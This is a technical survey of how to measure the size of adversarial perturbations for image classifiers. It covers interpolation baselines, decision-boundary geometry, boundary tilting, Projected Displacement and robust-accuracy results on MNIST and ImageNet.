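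On MNIST, the distance to the decision boundary in the direction of the closest digit of another class averaged about 4 in the ℓ2 norm for logistic regression, a linear classifier. In the adversarial direction, the distance averaged 1.64 for a small neural network. Because these figures come from different classifiers, dividing 1.64 by 4 does not give a relative size. For the classifiers compared, the boundary was closest in the adversarial direction and farthest in the random one.

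The same line search appears as a step in attacks that use only the predicted class. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image that the classifier already assigns to another class. This can be random noise or, in a targeted attack, any image that the classifier assigns to the target class. The attack then moves randomly along the decision boundary and keeps only changes that bring the image closer to the original. In the paper's minimal version, this walk begins at the starting image itself. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) begins with a line search that blends the starting image with the original and finds the boundary by bisection.

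For an attack that starts this way, the relative size is the share of the initial distance that would remain after a perfect search.

### Finding the first crossing

Bisection tests the midpoint of an interval, keeps the half whose ends have different predictions, and repeats. It quickly finds a point where the prediction changes, but not always the first one. Suppose the prediction differs from the one on x for t between 0.2 and 0.3, and again from 0.6 onwards. The prediction at t = 0.5 is the original one, so bisection discards the lower half. It ends at 0.6, three times the correct value of 0.2, which makes the relative size a third of what it should be.

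*Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* (2024) blends each image with its adversarial version and uses bisection to find the point where the margin, the highest score minus the score of the true class, reaches a chosen value. The paper states that bisection requires the margin not to decrease along the line between the two images, and that this should hold for most images. It is not guaranteed to hold for a line between two photographs.

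A safer search moves away from x in small steps until the prediction changes, then uses bisection within the last step. Tramèr and colleagues used steps of length 0.05, or about 80 steps for a distance of 4. The search can still miss a stretch of another class shorter than one step.

The step size can be set using a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the output can change per unit of distance. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2019) uses one to choose steps so short that the output is almost linear between neighbouring points. If the gap between the two highest scores is g and can shrink by at most K per unit of distance, the prediction cannot change within a distance of g/K. Repeated steps of that length, with g recomputed each time, therefore approach the first crossing without skipping it. However, the constant derived from a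 network's weights is usually a large overestimate, which makes the steps tiny.

How often a line crosses the boundary more than once depends on the network and the images. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary studied a network that separates ships from aeroplanes in CIFAR-10. For most pairs of images, the line crossed the boundary once, and both images were far from it. Multiple crossings were more frequent among test images than among training images. They also drew lines between all pairs of correctly classified ships in the test set, and 11% of these lines left the "ship" region and returned to it, crossing the boundary at least twice.

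The baseline is too long if the search along the line misses an earlier change in the prediction, and the minimal perturbation is too long if the attack is weak. The measured relative size is therefore a ratio of two upper bounds, and it can be too large or too small. A fine search along the line at least keeps the error in the baseline small, and it takes little compute because it covers only one dimension.

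### Why the ratio cannot exceed 1

Tramèr and colleagues report distances but not the ratio, so we derive its properties from the definition. Because each pixel of a blend lies between the corresponding pixels of two valid images, the blend is also a valid image. The change that takes x just past the first crossing therefore satisfies every condition of the minimal-perturbation problem. This means the minimal perturbation cannot be longer than the baseline, so the exact relative size is at most 1 in every norm.

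This gives evaluators a check that needs little computation. If an attack's perturbation is longer than the baseline, the attack missed a shorter one on the straight line between two known images. The evaluator can then use the crossing point instead, which brings the ratio down to 1. A ratio below 1 does not prove that the attack was good, because a much shorter perturbation may exist in another direction.

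Because of the limit, all robustness curves can also end at the same point, a relative size of 1, if the horizontal axis shows relative instead of absolute size. The exact robust error reaches 100% at or before that point, provided that every input has a baseline.

Both this ratio and α stay the same if we multiply all inputs by a constant, add a constant to every pixel or replace each pixel with a block of identical pixels, as long as we adjust the classifier to give the same predictions. The same is true of a perturbation's size relative to the inter-class distance.

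### The angle at a flat boundary

For a linear classifier with the score w·x + b, the whole line from x to x′ changes the score by w·(x′ − x), and the prediction changes once the score reaches zero. Hence α = |w·x + b| / |w·(x′ − x)|. The minimal ℓ2 perturbation has length |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂, so

relative size = |w·(x′ − x)| / (‖w‖₂ ‖x′ − x‖₂)

This relative size is the cosine of the angle between the line and the direction perpendicular to the boundary. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) uses the same geometry to express the distance to a flat boundary along a given direction as the distance to its closest point divided by this cosine. A relative size of 0.125 corresponds to an angle of about 83 degrees, so the line is nearly parallel to the boundary.

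In the four-pixel example, the classifier gives the "left" image a score of 0.6 and the "right" image A a score of −2.0. The prediction changes at α = 0.6/2.6 = 0.23. The images are 0.51 apart, so the baseline is 0.118. The minimal perturbation is 0.10, so its relative size is 0.85. Replacing the Euclidean length of the weights with their dual norm gives the formula for other norms. For the same two images, the relative size is 0.87 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.52 in the ℓ1 norm.

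The ratio removes the factor √n from the unit of length, but dimension can still affect it through the cosine. A direction unrelated to the weights, such as random noise, typically has a cosine of about 1/√n with them, which is 0.036 for MNIST, 0.018 for CIFAR-10 and 0.0026 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. A relative size of 0.125 is therefore seven times the typical value for a random direction on CIFAR-10, but nearly fifty times on the larger image. Lines between classes are not random directions, but much of the difference between two photographs, such as the background, may have little to do with their classes, so the ratio can fall as images get larger.

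For the same reason, x′ should be an image of another class rather than noise. Brendel and colleagues note that a line search in a random direction produces perturbations orders of magnitude larger than those from ordinary attacks.

### Which input of another class to use

Interpolating toward the nearest input of another class does not always give the shortest baseline. The table uses the three "right" images from the four-pixel example, where C is the image added to the data last.

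| Choice of x′ | ℓ2 distance from x | α | Baseline | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (nearest) | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.127 | 0.79 |
| A | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.118 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.122 | 0.82 |
| Average of A, B and C | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.121 | 0.83 |

The nearest image gives the longest baseline because its line meets the boundary at the angle farthest from perpendicular. The baseline also has an advantage over the inter-class distance in that it depends less on which images are in the data. In the table, B is more than twice as far away as C, yet the baselines differ by at most 8%. Adding C to the data reduced the inter-class distance by 29% but raised the baseline toward the nearest image by only 8%. For a flat boundary, the baseline depends on the direction of x′ but not on its distance.

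*CGBA* (2023) says that attacks aimed at a particular class usually use a binary search toward one randomly chosen image of that class. It suggests searching toward several images and keeping the shortest result, and finds that a few images are enough to improve an attack significantly. As a baseline, however, the shortest result depends on how many images the evaluator tries, because an additional image can shorten it but never lengthen it. A fair comparison between two data sets would need the same number of images per input.

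An average over several random images has no such drift, since a larger sample only makes it more precise. Sampling several images also shows how much the baseline varies from one line to another. The average seems better for comparing data sets, although it will usually be longer than the baseline of the best image.

One can also interpolate toward the average image of the other class, which needs no random choice, but the average may not be a realistic input. Tramèr and colleagues note that in DREBIN, a data set of Android programs for malware detection, the average of all malware is unlikely to correspond to any valid program.

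They also moved inputs in the direction of the difference between two class averages. The resulting line is parallel to the line between the averages and does not usually pass through either of them. For a linear classifier without errors and two equally common classes, it has a useful property. The score has a mean size of ½|w·(m₁ − m₂)|, where m₁ and m₂ are the class averages, and dividing by the change in score per unit of distance gives

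mean distance to the boundary = ½‖m₁ − m₂‖₂

The weights cancel, so every such classifier has the same mean baseline. Tramèr and colleagues state this as an upper limit, with an extra term for errors. The same steps give an equality when there are no errors.

For a linear classifier that tells 3s from 7s in MNIST with 98.2% accuracy, they report a cosine of 0.55 between the weights and the difference of the class averages. The formula for a flat boundary implies that the classifier's minimal perturbations are 55% as long as the changes needed in the direction of that difference. This appears to be the closest published result to a relative size of this kind.

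### The closest flip point

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary call a point on the decision boundary a flip point, because the classifier is undecided there. They look for the closest one by solving

minimise ‖z − x‖₂ subject to pᵢ(z) = pⱼ(z) and pₖ(z) ≤ pᵢ(z) for every other class k

where p(z) lists the network's output probabilities, i is the class predicted for x, and j is another class. With only two classes, the solution gives the minimal perturbation directly. With more, it gives one distance for each alternative class, and the smallest of them is the minimal perturbation.

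Their network had 12 hidden layers and a smooth activation function. Its input was 200 wavelet coefficients per image, which describe patterns at several scales, instead of the pixels. It classified 84.05% of the test images correctly. The small number of inputs makes the search easier, but the distances are hard to compare with those for pixel-based networks.

The problem is not convex, so no solver is guaranteed to find the closest point. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary used three software packages and their own algorithm. These nearly always converged to the same point, and one type of solver found a closer point for fewer than 5% of the images. The agreement is reassuring, but solvers that start from the same image could all miss the same closer point.

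One ship image shows how an attack with a fixed threshold can overstate the distance to the decision boundary. The usual attack, which maximises the error within an ℓ2 threshold of 0.5, changed the image by 0.494, but the closest flip point was only 0.178 away. The two changes differed in direction by only 12.7 degrees, and the line toward the attacked image crossed the boundary well before its end. If the boundary were flat there, the crossing would be at 0.178/cos 12.7° ≈ 0.182, and most of the excess length would come from going too far past the boundary, not from a poor direction. Tramèr and colleagues saw a similar gap on MNIST, where the attack made changes of length 5 but the boundary was on average 1.64 away in the same direction.

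A line search also improves on estimates based on the gradient at x alone. Treating the network as linear near x gave distances that were often too short, by a factor of about 2 for points within 0.01 of the boundary and by 20 or more for some points farther away. Following the gradient's direction until the prediction changed gave distances that averaged 1.06 times the distance to the closest flip point. But for 7% of the images, the line left the range of valid images before it reached the boundary, which cannot happen with a line between two valid images.

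### Angles and noise at the crossing

The cosine formula applies to flat boundaries, but neural networks have curved ones. Chen and colleagues show that even on a curved boundary, a point can be the closest one to x only if the line from x meets the boundary at a right angle. They prove that, for smooth two-class problems, their procedure approaches a point with this property, though it need not be the closest overall. If the line toward x′ crosses at a slant, a shorter perturbation exists nearby, but the angle alone does not determine how much shorter.

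Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2024) measured these angles in *Persistent Classification*. They used bisection to find a point where the line between two test images, or between a test image and an adversarial example, crosses the boundary. To find the boundary's normal at that point, they drew 5,000 random points very close to it, moved each one across the boundary with an attack, and located its crossing by bisection. They took the direction in which the 5,000 crossings varied least as the normal. This method needs at least about as many points as the input has values, so 5,000 are enough for an MNIST digit but not for a 224 × 224 colour image.

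Bell and colleagues plot the angles but do not give typical values. Both kinds of line tended to meet the boundary at a slant, with the adversarial lines closer to a right angle. One would expect this if the relative size is well below 1, but the plots do not show how far below.

They also studied how a prediction responds to random noise. An input's persistence is the largest standard deviation up to which normally distributed noise leaves the prediction unchanged with a probability of at least 0.7. For a flat boundary at distance m, the persistence is 1.9m, since a normal variable is less than 0.52 standard deviations above its mean with a probability of 0.7. The table gives the average persistence. The distortion is the root-mean-square size of the adversarial perturbations.

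| Data and network | Distortion | Persistence of natural images | Persistence of adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one layer, strong regularisation | 0.278 | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| MNIST, two hidden layers of 200 units | 0.087 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 4 channels | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.027 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 512 channels | 0.10 | 0.793 | 0.0929 |
| ImageNet goldfinches, AlexNet | 0.0194 | 0.0155 | 0.0049 |
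| ImageNet goldfinches, VGG-16 | 0.0154 | 0.0146 | 0.0011 |

For the convolutional networks in the table, natural images are 3 to 13 times as persistent as adversarial ones. Bell and colleagues take this as evidence that adversarial examples lie in narrow, cone-shaped regions surrounded by other classes. But an image just past a boundary would also have low persistence if the boundary were flat. Persistence depends heavily on where the attack stops. For the one-layer network, adversarial images are six times as persistent as natural ones, probably because the attack moved them deep into the other class.

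A test along the interpolation line is more convincing. For one goldfinch image, Bell and colleagues calculated the persistence of many blends between the original and an adversarial version that VGG-16 classified as an indigo bunting. Persistence dropped sharply where the line crossed the decision boundary. If the boundary were flat, persistence would shrink towards zero on both sides, so the sudden drop suggests that the boundary bends around the adversarial region. This evidence comes from a single pair of images, but it is a good reason to search for the minimal perturbation instead of inferring it from an angle.

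### A classifier that fails early

The most serious objection to the interpolation baseline is that it depends on the model. A classifier that changes its prediction early along the line has a short baseline, and dividing by a short baseline makes the perturbation look large. In the example with two inputs 10 apart, suppose a second classifier has a minimal perturbation of 0.25 and changes its prediction at α = 0.1. Its baseline is then 1, and its relative perturbation size is 0.25/1 = 0.25. This is twice the relative size for the first classifier, although its minimal perturbation is half as large.

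The four-pixel task shows that this can happen with ordinary linear classifiers. All four classifiers in the table label both the "left" image and the "right" image A correctly.

| Weights | Constant | Minimal ℓ2 perturbation | α | Relative size | Share of the distance to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, −1, 3, −1) | −3.4 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| (5, −1, 3, −1) | −3.9 | 0.017 | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
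| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | −0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.10 |

Changing the constant from −3.4 to −3.9 moves the boundary six times closer to the "left" image without affecting the relative size. The classifier in the last row withstands perturbations only half as large as the classifier in the first row does, but its relative size is higher. For linear classifiers, the relative size depends only on the direction of the weights, so it cannot show whether a boundary is too close to the data.

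The ratio measures how much an attacker gains by choosing the best direction instead of moving toward another class, so a classifier can score well by being equally fragile in both directions. The objection therefore succeeds if relative size is supposed to rank classifiers by robustness.

Reporting α alongside the relative size fixes most of this problem. In the table, α falls from 0.60 to 0.10 when the third classifier's constant changes, showing an early failure that isn't visible in the relative size. Multiplying the relative size by α gives the perturbation's size as a share of the distance to x′, a measure that doesn't use the classifier's own crossing point.

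How much this problem matters in practice depends on how far apart the boundaries of different classifiers lie along the same line. Tramèr and colleagues compared logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network on MNIST. Toward the closest digit of another class, the logistic regression boundary was on average about 4 from the starting digit, and the other classifiers' boundaries were less than 1 from that boundary. Their mean baselines therefore differed from the logistic regression baseline by less than a quarter. For such classifiers, the difference in baselines alone could not produce a twofold difference in relative size.

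They found larger differences in their experiment with 3s and 7s. They shifted every digit by a length of 4 toward the other class's average, and the true class remained obvious to a person.

| Classifier | Accuracy before the shift | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

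More than half of the digits had crossed the linear classifier's boundary within this distance, but only about a quarter were on the wrong side of the convolutional network's. The convolutional network probably has a longer baseline in this direction, so the same minimal perturbation would count as smaller for it. Adversarial training also moves the boundaries. In the adversarial direction, the average gap between an undefended network's boundary and another network's was 0.32 when the other network was also undefended and 0.63 when it was adversarially trained. The gap was also larger for adversarially trained networks in the direction of the closest digit of another class. The objection therefore applies more strongly to comparisons between defended and undefended networks than to comparisons among undefended ones.

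Comparing data sets is also difficult because each has its own classifier. If one classifier is much less accurate than the others, many of its inputs may lie close to the boundary in every direction. The baselines would then be short, making perturbations on that data set look large.

### Baselines that do not depend on the model

A denominator taken from the data alone avoids the objection. The simplest example is the mean inter-class distance κ of Fawzi and colleagues, but it depends on sample size, and Ding and colleagues found that robustness can differ even when the distances are the same. Half the distance between the class averages is more stable. It is also directly connected to interpolation, because it equals the mean baseline of every error-free linear classifier in that direction. However, it can be far too small when the images within each class vary a lot.

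An evaluator could also take the crossing points from a fixed reference classifier and use them for every model. A one-nearest-neighbour classifier would be a natural reference. Its minimal perturbation for a training input is at least half the inter-class distance, so the baseline for that input is also at least this large. With a shared reference, a classifier no longer gets a higher ratio because its prediction changes early in the interpolation. But the ratio can then exceed 1 even when the attack is strong, so a value above 1 no longer shows that the attack is weak.

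Even half the smallest distance in the data may be too large a scale. *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training* (2022) examines the perturbation sizes at which robust training requires a more complex decision boundary, and from this derives a radius for each data set that estimates how much robustness the distribution allows. On common image benchmarks, the radius is less than half the smallest nearest-neighbour distance.

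The ideal denominator would be the distance to a real change of class. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) estimates this distance for artificial images whose true class a program can compute. A differentiable process generates each image from latent variables, a short list of numbers that determine what the image contains. The study changes these variables in one direction, recomputes the true class, and records the smallest change that alters it. The direction comes from a network trained on a different version of the data, so that it does not reflect the errors of the network under study. The result is an upper bound on the distance to the true boundary, and it measures difficulty independently of the model. However, the distance is measured in the latent variables, because the true boundary is not defined for pixel values, so it cannot be used directly as the denominator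 for the length of a pixel perturbation.

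## Counting only the movement toward other classes

The baselines described so far change the divisor but still count a perturbation's full length, whatever its direction. In the four-pixel example, darkening both left pixels by 0.07 and brightening both right pixels by 0.07 cuts the left column's lead from 0.6 to 0.32. Brightening all four pixels by 0.07 leaves the lead at 0.6, yet both changes have the same size in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

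A perturbation can also make a classifier err without moving the input toward the other class. Darkening all four pixels by 0.11 lowers the example classifier's score from 0.6 to −0.06, so it outputs "right" although the left column's lead is unchanged. A measure that counts only movement toward other classes would give this perturbation a size of zero.

### The tilt of a linear boundary

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) compares linear classifiers with the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. The nearest-centroid boundary passes through the midpoint between the two averages, i and j, and is perpendicular to the line joining them. The shortest path across the boundary is therefore parallel to that line.

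For any other linear classifier, let m(i) be the mirror image of i, the point equally far away on the opposite side of the boundary. The strength of the adversarial examples affecting i's class is

strength = arctan(‖j − m(i)‖₂ / ‖i − m(i)‖₂)

The strength is zero when the two averages are mirror images of each other across the boundary, and it approaches 90° as the boundary approaches i. If the boundary passes through the midpoint, the two distances are ‖j − i‖₂ sin θ and ‖j − i‖₂ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the classifier's weights and the line joining the averages. The strength then equals θ, the tilt of the boundary. A minimal perturbation of length 1 moves the image by cos θ toward the other class's average. The same cosine gives the relative size in the interpolation baseline.

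The four-pixel data has only one "left" image, so we use it as the class average and compare it with the average of the three "right" images. The example classifier has a tilt of 34°. Its boundary is closer to the "left" image than to the "right" average, so the strength is 64° for the class "left" and 29° for the class "right". Lowering the constant in the score from −3.4 to −3.9 leaves the interpolation ratio unchanged but raises the strength for the class "left" to 86°. We can therefore use the strength, but not the interpolation ratio, to detect a boundary that is too close to one class.

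A boundary can tilt a long way without reducing accuracy if it tilts into a direction in which the data barely vary. Tanay and Griffin calculate the effect for normally distributed data with a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Rotating the boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the predictions.

They then trained support vector machines on the 3s and 7s of MNIST with different amounts of regularisation, a penalty that discourages a close fit to the training data. They also used artificial images whose left half is random noise and right half is black for one class and white for the other. They replaced 5% of these images with pure noise, so that a classifier could separate the training data perfectly only by overfitting. The last column gives the cosine of the tilt.

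| Classifier | Tilt | Movement toward the other average per unit of length |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, strongest regularisation | 4° | 1.00 |
| Digits, weakest regularisation | 83° | 0.13 |
| Digits, each pixel normalised first | 86° | 0.08 |
| Half-noise images, with regularisation | 3° | 1.00 |
| Half-noise images, without regularisation | 87° | 0.05 |

On the digits, the test error was lowest at an intermediate amount of regularisation. The classifier trained on normalised pixels had a test error of 1.2%, compared with 2.7% for a more strongly regularised one, so its tilt could not be detected from its accuracy. The most extreme classifier, trained after a transformation that gives every direction of the data equal variance, had a test error of 1.5%. Its boundary was so close to the data that a perturbation of about 10⁻¹⁸ could change a prediction.

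Image resolution mattered much less than the tilt. When Tanay and Griffin enlarged the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, the perturbation length needed to change the classification of 99% of the test images rose from 4.6 to 31, but the root-mean-square change stayed at about 0.16. Enlarging a digit adds pixels without adding detail, so this result may not hold for photographs that contain more detail at a higher resolution.

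Tanay and Griffin suspect that deep networks have a nonlinear version of the same tilt. Their evidence is that adversarial perturbations for strongly tilted linear classifiers are faint and noisy, like those for deep networks. This similarity suggests a common cause but does not establish one.

The strength is also useful only if the nearest-centroid classifier is a good reference. It is a poor one for Fawzi and colleagues' images of vertical and horizontal lines. The class averages are uniform grey images, one slightly brighter than the other, so the nearest-centroid classifier uses only brightness. Its strength is zero, yet it withstands perturbations only a seventh as large as the quadratic classifier does. Tanay and Griffin acknowledge that the nearest-centroid classifier can have adversarial examples too, but they treat it as the least affected linear classifier.

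### Strong adversarial examples

Shi and Ding (2019), in *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification*, take the direction of the perturbation into account when defining adversarial examples. They consider two equally common classes that follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and, in the simplest case, a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The classes differ only along the line between the means, which they call the signal direction. An ordinary adversarial example changes the prediction with a perturbation of length at most ε. A strong adversarial example also moves the input by at most s along the signal direction.

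The most damaging change under both limits moves s along the signal direction and uses the remaining length, √(ε² − s²), at a right angle to it. For a linear classifier with tilt θ and a boundary through the midpoint, the error rate under such changes is

Q((‖μ‖₂ − s) cos θ − √(ε² − s²) sin θ)

where Q(t) is again the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. The formula counts ordinary errors too and holds as long as s is at most ε cos θ. Without the second limit, the error rate is Q(‖μ‖₂ cos θ − ε).

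Shi and Ding illustrate the difference with inputs of 19 × 19 values, shown as grey images in which only the centre cell depends on the class. They set ‖μ‖₂ to 4, ε to 5.7 and s to 1.2, and show three changes of length 5.7 to the same image. The random change is hard to see. An ordinary adversarial change alters the centre cell so much that a person would also name the other class. A strong one leaves the centre cell recognisable but still causes a support vector machine to misclassify the image. The table gives error rates calculated from the formulas for these settings.

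| Tilt | No perturbation | Any change up to 5.7 | Strong adversarial examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.003% | 95.5% | 0.3% |
| 10° | 0.004% | 96.1% | 3.7% |
| 20° | 0.009% | 97.4% | 23.4% |
| 30° | 0.027% | 98.7% | 64.1% |

No linear classifier withstands unrestricted changes of this length, because most inputs are less than 5.7 from the midpoint along the signal direction. Once the movement in that direction is limited, the best classifier is almost perfectly robust, so nearly all of a tilted classifier's error on adversarial examples comes from its tilt. A tilt of 20° barely affects ordinary accuracy, but it raises the error on strong adversarial examples to almost a quarter.

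The tilt matters more as the dimension grows. Random noise in n dimensions has a typical length of √n, here 19, so Shi and Ding argue that a realistic ε should also grow with √n. The tilt must then shrink faster than 1/√n for a classifier to approach the best possible result.

Training alone does not achieve this. Shi and Ding took a trained support vector machine and set all but its ten largest weights to zero, which brought the error close to the optimum. But the method failed when they spread the same signal evenly over all 361 cells, because it needs the signal to be concentrated in a few cells.

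Shi and Ding also show two changes to an MNIST digit 1, each with an ℓ2 norm of about 2.3. One comes from an attack and fools a network, although the digit is still a 1. They made the other by hand, and in their judgement a person would no longer read it as a 1. A classifier robust to every change of this size would have to get the second image wrong. But digits have no single signal direction, and they concede that such a direction is hard to define outside the linear case.

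### Projected Displacement

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, replace the single signal direction with a set of directions for each input. They call a direction u of length 1 unsafe at x if moving along it eventually changes the true class. Let g(x, u) be the distance from x to the first such change. The exact Projected Displacement of a perturbation δ is

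PD\*(x, δ) = largest value of max(δ · u, 0) / g(x, u) over all unsafe directions u

δ · u is the distance the perturbation moves the input along u. Dividing it by g(x, u) gives the fraction of the distance to a real change of class, and taking the maximum with zero discards movement away from the other class. Doubling a perturbation doubles its score, but reversing it can give a very different score. The same perturbation can also have different scores at different inputs.

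The main theorem states that no valid change with a score of at most 1 alters the true class. To see why, suppose that a change of length t does alter it. The direction of the change is then unsafe, and the true class first changed at some distance g smaller than t. In that direction alone, the score is t/g, which is more than 1. (The proof assumes that the regions belonging to the classes are open sets, so an input never lies exactly on the true boundary.)

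A classifier without errors therefore passes every test at a threshold of 1. An allowed change to x does not alter its true class, so a classifier that switches from that class to another has misclassified the changed input. Full robustness at this threshold never conflicts with accuracy, whereas under an ordinary norm even a perfect classifier fails if the threshold is large enough.

A score above 1 does not prove that the true class has changed. Muthukumar and colleagues do not work out the case of a flat true boundary, but the definition leads to a simple formula. If the boundary is a distance D from x, n is the direction straight toward it, and the limits of the input space don't interfere, then

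PD\*(x, δ) = (‖δ‖₂ + δ · n) / (2D)

A perturbation parallel to the boundary has δ · n = 0 but scores half as much as an equally long one straight toward the boundary, because the directions between the two are also unsafe and the perturbation moves the input partly in those directions. The exact score therefore includes some sideways movement, and a parallel perturbation longer than 2D scores above 1 without moving the input closer to the boundary.

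### Estimating the score from training inputs

For photographs, nobody can calculate where the true class changes. Muthukumar and colleagues therefore choose k representative training inputs from each class and use only the directions from x to the representatives x̃ of other classes. They replace the distance to the true boundary with a fixed share β of the distance to x̃:

PD(x, δ) = largest value of max(δ · (x̃ − x), 0) / (β‖x̃ − x‖₂²) over all representatives x̃ of other classes

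With β = 1, the measure would place the boundary at x̃ itself, although the true class must change before that point. The paper uses β = 1/2, which places the boundary halfway to x̃, and describes this as a heuristic choice.

Suppose x is at (0, 0) and the only representative of another class is at (4, 0). With β = 1/2, the score is the movement to the right divided by 2. The last column gives the exact score if the true boundary is the vertical line halfway between the two points.

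| Perturbation | Length | Movement toward (4, 0) | Estimated score | Exact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| (1, 3) | 3.16 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.04 |

The estimate does not count upward movement because it includes only one unsafe direction. A second representative at (4, 4) would raise the score of (0, 3) from 0 to 0.75 and the score of (1, 3) from 0.5 to 1.

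With β = 1/2, the score is at most 1 exactly when the altered image is at least as close to x as to every representative of another class. The paper does not mention this, but it follows from expanding the squared distances. A threshold of 1 therefore allows the region that a one-nearest-neighbour classifier would give to x if its only other training inputs were those representatives. The true class can change within this region, so the theorem about the true labelling does not carry over to the estimate.

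Muthukumar and colleagues start with a random training image in each class. They then repeatedly add the image whose pixel values have the lowest cosine similarity to those of the images already chosen. To set k, they recommend finding the smallest value at which every change from one training image to another of a different class scores above 1. On ImageNet this was 20. Their computing resources limited k to 50, and after searching between 20 and 50 they chose 50.

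### Keeping an attack within the allowed set

An attack must bring a perturbation back into the allowed set when its score exceeds the threshold ε. Each representative limits the movement in its direction to εβ‖x̃ − x‖₂, so the allowed perturbations form a convex set with flat sides. If a perturbation exceeds one of these limits, subtracting the excess movement in that direction brings it back to that limit. Muthukumar and colleagues repeat this step, each time for the limit exceeded by the largest amount. They describe the result as an exact projection, but repeating this step does not always find the closest allowed perturbation.

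They also offer a faster method, which multiplies the whole perturbation by ε/PD(x, δ). In the example with one representative at (4, 0), the perturbation (3, 2) has a score of 1.5. Subtracting the excess gives (2, 2), while scaling gives (2, 1.33). Both have a score of 1, but scaling also shortens the upward movement, which the threshold does not restrict. An attack that relies on scaling can therefore miss allowed perturbations that cause errors.

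### Ordinary corruptions of ImageNet photographs

Muthukumar and colleagues tested whether the score separates changes that preserve the true class from changes that alter it. For changes that preserve the class, they applied 30 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to 5,000 ImageNet validation images. The corruptions include noise, blur, compression, weather effects and partial covering of the image. For changes that alter the class, they used the difference between two validation images with different labels. They compared the average scores with those of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms and of DreamSim, a neural network fine-tuned on human judgements of how similar two images look.

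The cut-offs were set at about half the average score for class-altering changes: 1 for Projected Displacement, 0.5 for ℓ∞ and 0.25 for DreamSim. Many harmless corruptions were as large in the ℓ∞ norm as a change to another class, so any ℓ∞ threshold that excluded class-altering changes would also exclude many harmless corruptions. Projected Displacement and DreamSim both admitted most corruptions while excluding class-altering changes. Their scores also rose fairly steadily with corruption severity, unlike the ℓ∞ norm.

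The full list of published scores for one photograph of a lionfish shows where the measures disagree. The measures use different scales, so the table gives each corruption's score as a share of the score for a change to another class. These shares are calculated from the published values, all at severity 5.

| Corruption | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Projected Displacement | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 98% | 70% | 15% | 56% |
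| Gaussian blur | 70% | 18% | 13% | 41% |
| JPEG compression | 57% | 15% | 4% | 16% |
| Brightness | 52% | 65% | 43% | 31% |
| Fog | 68% | 55% | 57% | 77% |
| Snow | 91% | 95% | 77% | 83% |

Projected Displacement has its clearest advantage on noise. A noise perturbation is a long vector, but it moves the image only slightly toward any particular photograph, so its score is low. Of the 49 corruptions listed for the lionfish, 8 exceed the cut-off of 1 for Projected Displacement, while 36 exceed the cut-off for ℓ∞. For DreamSim, the number is between 16 and 18, depending on whether two values that round to 0.25 exceed the cut-off.

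The scores for weather are harder to interpret. Muthukumar and colleagues treat all the corruptions as preserving the class, but they say severe weather scores high because it removes most of the signal. They report no test in which people labelled the corrupted images, which would show whether the class is preserved. Another possible reason for the high scores is geometric. Fog and snow make an image paler and more uniform, which may bring it closer to pale images of other classes regardless of what it depicts.

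Some blurred images also exceed the cut-off. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the paper, compares four changes to a photograph of a rose hip, each with an ℓ∞ size of 240/255. A change to another class scores 3.16, Gaussian noise 0.82 and a change in colour saturation 0.38. Motion blur scores 1.30, although the paper describes it as preserving the class. The change to another class correctly scores highest, but a threshold of 1 would also reject the harmless blur.

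### The robust accuracy of existing models

The corruption tests do not involve a classifier. To test existing networks, Muthukumar and colleagues attacked six robust ImageNet models from RobustBench with AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ threshold of 16/255. They then moved each perturbation into the set of perturbations whose Projected Displacement is also at most 16/255, or about 0.063.

They repeated the test with two variants of the score. PD-S counts only the pixels inside an automatically generated outline of the object. In one example, a change confined to the background had an ordinary score of 1.4 and a PD-S score of 0. PD-W gives more weight to movement toward classes closely related to the true one. Replacing the ordinary score with either variant changed each model's accuracy by at most one percentage point. The table gives the share of images that each model still classified correctly, with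 the ordinary score in the last column.

| Model | ℓ∞ limit only | ℓ∞ and Projected Displacement limits |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 25% | 32% |
| Swin-B | 12% | 21% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 10% | 19% |
| ConvNeXt-B-ConvStem | 9% | 19% |
| ViT-S-ConvStem | 5% | 13% |
| XCiT-L12 | 4% | 17% |

The additional limit raises accuracy by only 7 to 13 percentage points. The best model still misclassifies 68% of the images, including those it gets wrong without an attack. The perturbations that cause errors have scores of at most 0.063, about a sixteenth of the threshold in the theorem. Movement toward the sampled images of other classes is therefore too small to justify most of the errors.

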